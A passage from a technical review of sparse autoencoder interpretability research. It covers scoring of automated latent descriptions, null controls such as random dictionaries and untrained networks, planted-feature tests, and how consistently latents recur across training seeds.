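Detection, fuzzing and simulation can give very different scores to the same description. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use disagreement between scores to help identify what is wrong with a description. Their software shows the descriptions that three language models wrote for each of 16,384 latents in Gemma-2-9B, along with each description's detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The embedding score measures whether the description is closer in meaning to passages that activate the latent than to other passages. If detection is high and fuzzing is low, the description has probably captured the topic of the passages but missed the specific tokens that activate the latent.

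Paulo and colleagues report an opposite case. A latent that fires mostly on "is" had a description about verbs that link a subject to further information. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the judge could see the marked word and recognise it as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because linking verbs are very common and the description didn't specify which ones activate the latent. Another description, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily recognise a marked web address but couldn't predict which parts of it would activate the latent.

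The scores also depend on arbitrary choices in the pipeline. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues rescored about 250 latents in each of two models, changing one choice at a time. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. When they drew a new random sample of example passages, this share was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other for detection, and about zero in both for simulation. For detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents from one sample overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict.

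Averages over many latents were steadier. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. But the choice of SAE design explained at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the pipeline choices combined. A small difference in average score between two designs, each tested on one sample of text, is therefore weak evidence that one has more interpretable latents. A single latent's score is also weak evidence unless repeating the test gives a similar result.

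It is unclear which metric to prefer. Paulo and colleagues asked people to grade 81 descriptions and found that fuzzing agreed with them best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they made, even when they only reworded the description, and found detection the most stable overall. A metric can match human opinion fairly well on average and still be too noisy to trust for a single latent. Human grades are also limited, because checking a description against particular passages doesn't show how much other text it would fit.

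### What human raters add

A language model asked to describe a latent will nearly always supply a description, but human raters can first consider whether the latent's examples have anything in common. Kim and colleagues had three experts sort latents into categories, including "well explained" and "noisy" (the examples showed no coherent pattern). Each expert classified about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of the dictionary. Overall, 45–51% of latents were classified as well explained and 43–46% as noisy.

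Those percentages are rough because the classifier extended the experts' labels poorly. To check its labels, one of the researchers relabelled 233 latents with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the new labels was 0.60–0.65 for the experts' own labels but only 0.23–0.29 for the classifier's.

On the same reference set, a rule that used only scores, with default thresholds, passed 58% of the noisy latents as well explained and identified only 10% as noisy. The experts identified 67–87% in their sessions. But the rule accepted descriptions with an average score above 0.35, which is lenient because guessing gives 0.5 on each metric. A stricter rule might have identified more.

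The experts were fallible too. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.48–0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how readily they called a latent noisy. One expert read the automated descriptions before looking at the examples and later had to reverse three judgements. In one case, the expert at first found few matches for the description "missing", but later noticed that the examples contained phrases such as "citation omitted". The other two experts looked at the examples first and didn't have this problem.

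### Stronger explainers

In 2024, a better explainer seemed to make little difference. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to human descriptions. In 2026, Paulo and colleagues found much larger gains with newer explainers and a different test. The table gives each explainer's generative accuracy, the percentage of texts written from a description that make the latent fire. The default labels on Neuronpedia come from GPT-4o-mini.

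| Studied model | Default label | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, earlier layer | 21% | 40% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, later layer | 28% | 49% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, earlier layer | 34% | 56% | 54% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later layer | 28% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-27B, earlier layer | 38% | 44% | 35% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-27B, later layer | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

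Stronger models nearly doubled the accuracy on Gemma-2-9B but helped much less on Gemma-2-27B, where GPT-5 did slightly worse than the default in one layer. Even the best labels in the table failed on more than 40% of the texts.

The descriptions probably cause most of these failures. When Tian and colleagues had a model write texts from examples instead, latents fired on roughly 85–94% of them. The comparison is loose because the dictionaries differ and Tian and colleagues had filtered out many difficult latents. But they also noticed in early trials that adding an automated description to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, which they attribute to the descriptions being too general.

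SAEExplainer, the method in the last column, trains a language model to describe a latent from its decoder direction, which is inserted into the model's own internal activity, rather than from example texts. The model then proposes several labels for each latent, another model writes texts from them, and training favours the labels whose texts activate the latent most strongly. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also train a model to describe decoder directions. They report that it works on latents from dictionaries it was not trained on and, with a small adapter, on latents from other language models.

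SAEExplainer's labels are more distinctive as well as more accurate. In tests by He and colleagues, latents with very different directions received similar descriptions 15.9% of the time with the default labels, 6.7% with Claude's and 3.7% with SAEExplainer's.

However, the training closely resembles the test in the table, and that test can't detect a label that is too narrow. A label that named just one of a latent's triggers could score 100%. On a separate measure of how well labels capture the inputs that activate a latent in Gemma-2-9B, SAEExplainer scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in the earlier layer (77.3 against 77.0) and lower in the later one (84.3 against 86.3).

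## Controls: planted features, random dictionaries and untrained networks

Even if a description predicts a latent's firing with 90% accuracy, the SAE may not have found something the network learned, because the same procedure might do almost as well on a network that has learned nothing. To find out, researchers run the whole analysis again on a null control, which is a version of the system with the learned content removed, and compare the scores.

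### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They analysed the scan with methods standard at the time and found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. They had run thousands of separate statistical tests without correcting for the fact that about one in 20 will come out positive by chance at the usual threshold.

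It is easy to make the same mistake with SAEs. If a dictionary has 16,384 latents and none is related to a concept, about 820 will still correlate with it by chance at the 5% significance level.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has many dead salmons of its own, and that correcting for multiple tests removes only the easy ones. In the harder cases, a result is far better than chance but no better than the result from a randomised network. The paper therefore proposes a test against such networks. Researchers compute a score for the trained network, repeat the entire analysis on B copies with random weights, and calculate

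p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

For example, a linear probe on any layer of BERT, an early language model, can classify film reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than guessing. But no layer gave significantly better results than 100 randomly initialised copies of the same network. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the random copies. Random copies can do well because each word still enters the network as its own fixed list of numbers, and random layers scramble this information without destroying it.

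A probe on a random network picks up real information about the text, and it would do so again on new text. The error is to credit that information to what the network learned. The salmon's active regions, by contrast, were noise, and a second scan would probably have shown different ones.

The right control depends on the question. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomising only the layers above them tests whether those layers add anything. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the embeddings alone could predict the coordinates of named places with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly. So most of the geographic information was already in the embeddings, and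 the trained layers added a little.

A network that passes such a test has learned something, but a particular explanation of it may still be wrong, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the field's deeper problem. To check whether an SAE finds the right features, researchers need a case where they already know what those features are.

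### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data by picking 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 of them, at varying strengths, to make each activation. They then trained SAEs of four designs on this data, giving each the correct settings of 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

To measure recovery, they matched each planted feature to the latent whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a random dictionary of this size, the best match for a planted feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35.

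When all the features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When 3,200 directions share a 100-dimensional space, many wrong combinations evidently come fairly close to the right one.

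In the second version of the test, some features were much more frequent than others, as seems to be the case in real networks. The most frequent appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. With frequencies spread this way, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. TopK may therefore have found nearly everything that mattered for reconstruction. The other designs missed features responsible for at least 40% of the activity but still explained 71% of the variance, so part of their reconstruction must have come from latents that matched no planted feature.

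Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features are correlated and theirs were not, and argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. But their data may already be harder than real activations in one respect, the interference between features. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference in a simple dot-product reading has a typical size of √(20/100), or 0.45, when the true strength is 1. About 40 absent features would then give a higher reading than a typical present one, and only 20 are present. In their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, about 160 of 73,728 latents are active in 2,304 dimensions. If real features were random directions in these proportions, the interference would be about 0.26, and only about five absent features would give a higher reading than a typical present one, while 160 are present.

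Still, TopK's success shows that the task was possible. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. With 100 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three controls that had random parts. They trained the SAEs and the controls on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using the same data and settings.

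- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

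The main comparison uses BatchTopK SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma. The best control explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on recognising a concept from a single latent. On RAVEL, the fact-editing test, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

No single control achieved all of these scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the others from the soft-frozen decoder, as the fuller results show:

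| BatchTopK SAE, Gemma-2-2B | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give 0.5 on the probing tests. Each control does clearly worse than the trained autoencoder on at least one measure, and the frozen encoder does worse on all of them. The frozen encoder is also the only control that randomises when latents fire, which is what the descriptions are about. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that latents can be easy to describe without learned decoder directions, but not that they can be nearly as easy to describe if the encoder has not learned when they should fire.

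The frozen decoder in the table also contains some learned content. Its random directions follow the covariance of real activations, so they point more often along directions where the activations vary a lot. With random directions that ignored the data, its explained variance was 0.43.

The editing scores average how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. In the Llama experiments, one control explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485 on editing, while the corresponding trained SAE scored 0.527. The test could therefore barely separate good dictionaries from bad ones there, and the same was true of a later layer of Gemma.

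Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and controls. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used three training runs per SAE, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

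The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on most tests, so the interpretation of these results depends heavily on whether it counts as random. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction still leaves considerable room for learning.

Let u be a latent's random starting direction and t a direction that would be useful to learn, both of length 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles, so take their dot product to be 0. The latent can then move to

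v = 0.8u + 0.6t

The length of v is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and its cosine with u is 0.8, so the constraint allows it. The cosine of v with t is 0.6. The best match for t among 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

The sum of several latents can be closer to t than any one of them is alone. If ten latents with unrelated starting directions all move towards t in this way and fire together at equal strength, their random parts partly cancel, and the cosine between their sum and t is 0.92.

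Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature direction t lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a good argument that no latent can match t exactly, but it doesn't rule out a latent having a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t, which is enough to carry a good deal of information about it.

Their own results suggest that this freedom matters. They repeated the experiment with stricter limits. For each limit, the table shows the result and the largest cosine possible with an unrelated direction. All the random starting directions here were chosen without using the data.

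| Minimum cosine with start | Largest possible cosine with t | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (completely frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The largest improvement comes between a completely frozen decoder and one that can barely move. Explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.69, more than half of the gap between the frozen decoder and full training, and editing improved from 0.56 to 0.68. Single-latent probing shows no such trend, which fits the researchers' view that it is a poor measure of whether the directions are right. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one is likely to correlate with the concept even if the directions are wrong.

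The encoder in this control is trained without restriction, and it alone determines when a latent fires. Descriptions and probes both test when latents fire, so on those two tests a soft-frozen SAE is better thought of as a handicapped SAE than as a random one.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 partly because of what they saw during ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. The researchers suggest that SAEs may get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions. This is plausible, but small adjustments to thousands of directions can add up to a lot of learning.

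### What a tie with a control implies

If a trained SAE and a truly random one get the same score on a test, the score is not evidence for or against the trained SAE having found real features. Someone who thought the odds were even before seeing the score should still think so afterwards.

Korznikov and colleagues originally drew a stronger conclusion, writing in the February 2026 abstract that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised abstract, they conclude only that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and in the paper they now describe their findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The scores for the frozen controls are the same in both abstracts and support only the narrower conclusion, though the planted-feature test gives a separate reason to doubt three of the designs.

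TopK SAEs recovered planted features best, but on Gemma, TopK SAEs with frozen parts scored close to fully trained ones, as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. That inference seems too strong, because if these metrics can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, they can't show that TopK fails to do so on Gemma.

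They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three controls alongside it, repeat the runs, and report the gap between the design and the controls separately for each metric. Beating the controls by a wide margin would be much better evidence for a design than a high score alone.

### Untrained networks

Another approach is to leave the SAE alone and randomise the network it studies. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

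- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a version with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a version that keeps the trained embeddings and redraws everything else
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. Scores for the three random networks were broadly similar to those for the trained model across model sizes and layers, while the noise control scored at about chance.

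For the largest model, Heap and colleagues also give details of individual latents chosen at random, including ten for each version from the sampled layers up to layer 16. These ten have an average score of 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the version that keeps only the trained embeddings, and 0.51 for the noise control. Ten latents are too few to measure the gap between the first two, but both are clearly far above the third. The highest-scoring latent from the version with only trained embeddings fires on the word "record", and its description scored 0.97.

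Explained variance was also similar for trained and random networks in many settings. Loss recovered is not a useful comparison here, because a random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations barely changes the loss. The description scores also depended little on the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, much smaller SAEs with only four active latents reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their latents were about as easy to describe.

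The noise control helps to explain why random networks do so well. It uses the trained model's weights, yet its latents are impossible to describe, because no token has a consistent vector. In the random networks, each token does have one. Text is sparse from the start, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and a random layer can preserve this structure. If an activation is a sparse sum x = Σ aⱼfⱼ and a layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the result is

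Wx = Σ aⱼ(Wfⱼ)

The directions have changed but keep the same strengths, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input. Real layers also have non-linear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a non-linear step could make their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs were pure noise. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in a transformer.

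One measure did separate trained networks from random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Token entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and higher for one that fires on many. In the trained models, it rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later layers represented more abstract properties. In the random networks it stayed low, because most latents fired on only one or a few tokens.

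High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, since the noise control had high entropy throughout, but entropy is more informative alongside description scores. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description tended to score. The trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to describe. One in layer 20 fires on surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman, and its description scored 0.90. Detecting surnames takes more than a consistent vector for a single word, which is all a latent needs to detect "record".

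Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar difference in 2023, when they randomised the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents fired on single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them.

Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which suggested a stronger claim than the current title does. They now state that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. Other researchers mostly disputed the interpretation rather than the data. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but thought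 the scoring pipeline partly explained them. The entropy results support this explanation. A score that gives as much credit for detecting one word as for detecting surnames will hide much of what training adds.

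## Whether a second training run finds the same features

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on an arbitrary number called the seed. If a researcher trains again on the same activations with a different seed, the new dictionary will usually fit about as well as the old one, but it may contain different latents. A latent that appears in only one run could come from the starting weights. If it keeps reappearing across seeds, it must have some other cause, either in the studied model or in something else the runs have in common.

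### Matching latents across runs

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers usually match latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The simplest method pairs each latent with the closest one in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

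Suppose latents A1 and A2 in one run have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 in the other run, and 0.2 and 0.3 with B2. The simple method matches both to B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because that gives a higher total cosine (0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2) than the alternative (0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0). This leaves A2 with a poor match.

Most studies count two latents as the same if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7, which puts them within 46 degrees of each other. Such pairs don't occur by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. But the choice of 0.7 is arbitrary, and it greatly affects how many latents match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data for the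 language model Qwen3-8B. In one comparison, 73% of latents had a match at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

With many runs, researchers can estimate a latent's stability, the probability that a similar latent reappears when they train again from another seed. Suppose they compare one dictionary with 95 others. A latent with a match in 93 of them has an estimated stability of 93/95, or 0.98, and a latent with a match in only 3 of them has 3/95, or 0.03. A common convention calls latents stable at 0.95 or above and unstable at 0.05 or below.

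### How much two runs share

Earlier work on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents recurred, but it used fairly small ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found far less agreement between TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

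Only 42% of the latents passed. For a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% passed. Comparing each latent with its closest counterpart, instead of matching latents one-to-one, made almost no difference to the results.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So the instability is concentrated in certain latents, which an average over the dictionary does not show.

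Some of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The latent assigned to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss patterns that another run finds, although latents that recurred more often had better descriptions on average.

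Agreement between runs fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activations and should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may partly explain any similarity between dictionaries in that collection.

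### Attempts to raise agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that runs can agree much better than this, and that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure, PW-MCC (the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient), is the average similarity between one-to-one partners:

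PW-MCC = (1/m) Σ |cos(dⱼ, d′ⱼ)|

Here m is the number of latents, and d′ⱼ is the direction in the other run that one-to-one matching assigns to dⱼ. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached about 0.80 on Pythia-160M.

PW-MCC averages the cosine similarities of matched latents, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents recurred. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the score would be 0.80 but only 50% of the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7, whereas all of them would pass if every pair had a cosine of 0.8. Song and colleagues also tried a range of training settings for each design and reported the highest PW-MCC, so a researcher who chose settings for other reasons would probably get a lower figure.

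Common latents matched much more closely across runs than rare ones. Between two runs, the most frequently active latents had a mean cosine of 0.96, and the rarest had 0.51. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and at 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

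Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement between runs. Under certain conditions, every run must find the same directions if the TopK SAEs reconstruct the data almost perfectly and their encoders recover the right feature strengths. But real SAEs leave a good deal of reconstruction error. The theorem also assumes that the data include a special set of examples. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, the number of examples in that set has more than 360 digits. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can check this assumption on real data, and they treat the agreement they measured as an empirical result.

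Low agreement doesn't always mean the dictionaries are wrong. In one artificial test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents to find 80 planted features. The average cosine between a planted feature and the latent matched to it was 0.95, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. Each run had found nearly all the features, but the spare latents differed between runs.

Penalising large weights is a simpler way to raise agreement. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK training on Pythia-70M. Among latents that were still usable after training, the share that passed a strict test like Paulo and Belrose's rose from under 2% to about 35%.

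The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. In the SAEs with 40 active latents, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The 35% of these that were shared come to about 600, compared with at most 330 without the penalty, so the gain in absolute numbers is much smaller than the gain in percentage terms. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small dictionary without the penalty.

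### Stable and unstable latents

Two or three runs are too few to estimate the stability of an individual latent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, using the same activations in the same order for all of them. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable.

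Unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their descriptions tended to be about spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, or words beginning with "Div". Stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to", "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could sort latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

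To compare how much stable and unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. At the average rates, this overcompensates, since the removed unstable latents would fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and raised GPT-2's loss only modestly, while removing the stable ones worsened both measures much more.

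More training helped only up to a point. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE made more difference, as these results for the same layer show:

| SAE design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
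| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 11.8% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. Song and colleagues instead found TopK more consistent than ReLU. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly, and PW-MCC weights these the same as any other latent. The most consistent design seems to depend on the training settings and the measure.

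Someone with only one dictionary can't measure stability directly, but may be able to predict it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested six statistics that need only one run. The best was the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. All six together reached 87%. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be easier for every run to find.

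### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent can fail to reappear even when the new run represents the same information. Suppose one run has three latents along the axes x, y and z of a three-dimensional space, and another run has latents in these directions:

- (2, −1, 2)/3
- (2, 2, −1)/3
- (−1, 2, 2)/3

These are also three unit vectors at right angles to each other, so they span the same space. But every cosine between the two sets is either 2/3 or −1/3. No latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7, and all of them do at 0.65.

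Gerasimov and colleagues think that something like this explains much of the instability. In GPT-2, the leading directions of the unstable latents in one run approximated the space spanned by the unstable latents in other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another. The unstable latents in different runs apparently cover the same regions of activation space but divide them up differently.

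These regions are large, though. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents spread over about 450–500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap substantially, so overlap between the regions' leading directions is better evidence than overlap between the whole regions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with planted features. They placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs, although different runs found similar planes. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but latents in real models may also be unstable for other reasons.

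Combining runs can produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the most reproducible latents and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had similar benchmark scores. The extra training made some latents less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions are somewhat useful for reconstruction.

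### Training with less data

Ghosh and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained four SAE designs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the full data (about 5, 25 and 50 million tokens). They compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on the full 500 million tokens.

Most SAEBench scores dropped little, if at all, with 5 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, loss recovered fell by 0.007, the description score by 0.032 and the fact-editing score by 0.024. Differences on the other five tests were not statistically significant, but a comparison of only four pairs of SAEs could easily have missed real differences. For ReLU SAEs, absorption was worse with the full data.

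The latents themselves changed much more. The next table gives the results for Gemma. In a strict match, a latent is paired with the same latent in the reference SAE whether they are matched by encoder weights or by decoder directions, and both cosine similarities are above 0.7.

| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK | Strict match, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
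| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

An SAE can therefore score nearly as well as the reference on standard benchmarks even when almost none of its directions closely match the reference's. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. If they did, the shared start probably helps to explain why so many latents were matched to the same partner, even at 5 million tokens, where the average cosine was only 0.45. Ghosh and colleagues also don't report a comparison between two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens. Two such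 runs might agree on well under 100% of their latents, so it is unclear how far 29% is below the achievable maximum.

### Why the percentages differ

The published figures range from under 2% to about 80%, but they measure different things:

| Study | Comparison | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, two seeds | Strict match | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, three seeds | Average cosine | 0.80 |
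| Jedryszek and Crook, no penalty | Pythia-70M, three seeds | Strict match | under 2% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, three seeds | Decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 96 seeds | Average share of runs with a decoder match | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 96 seeds | Decoder match in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 50 million against 500 million tokens | Strict match | 29% |

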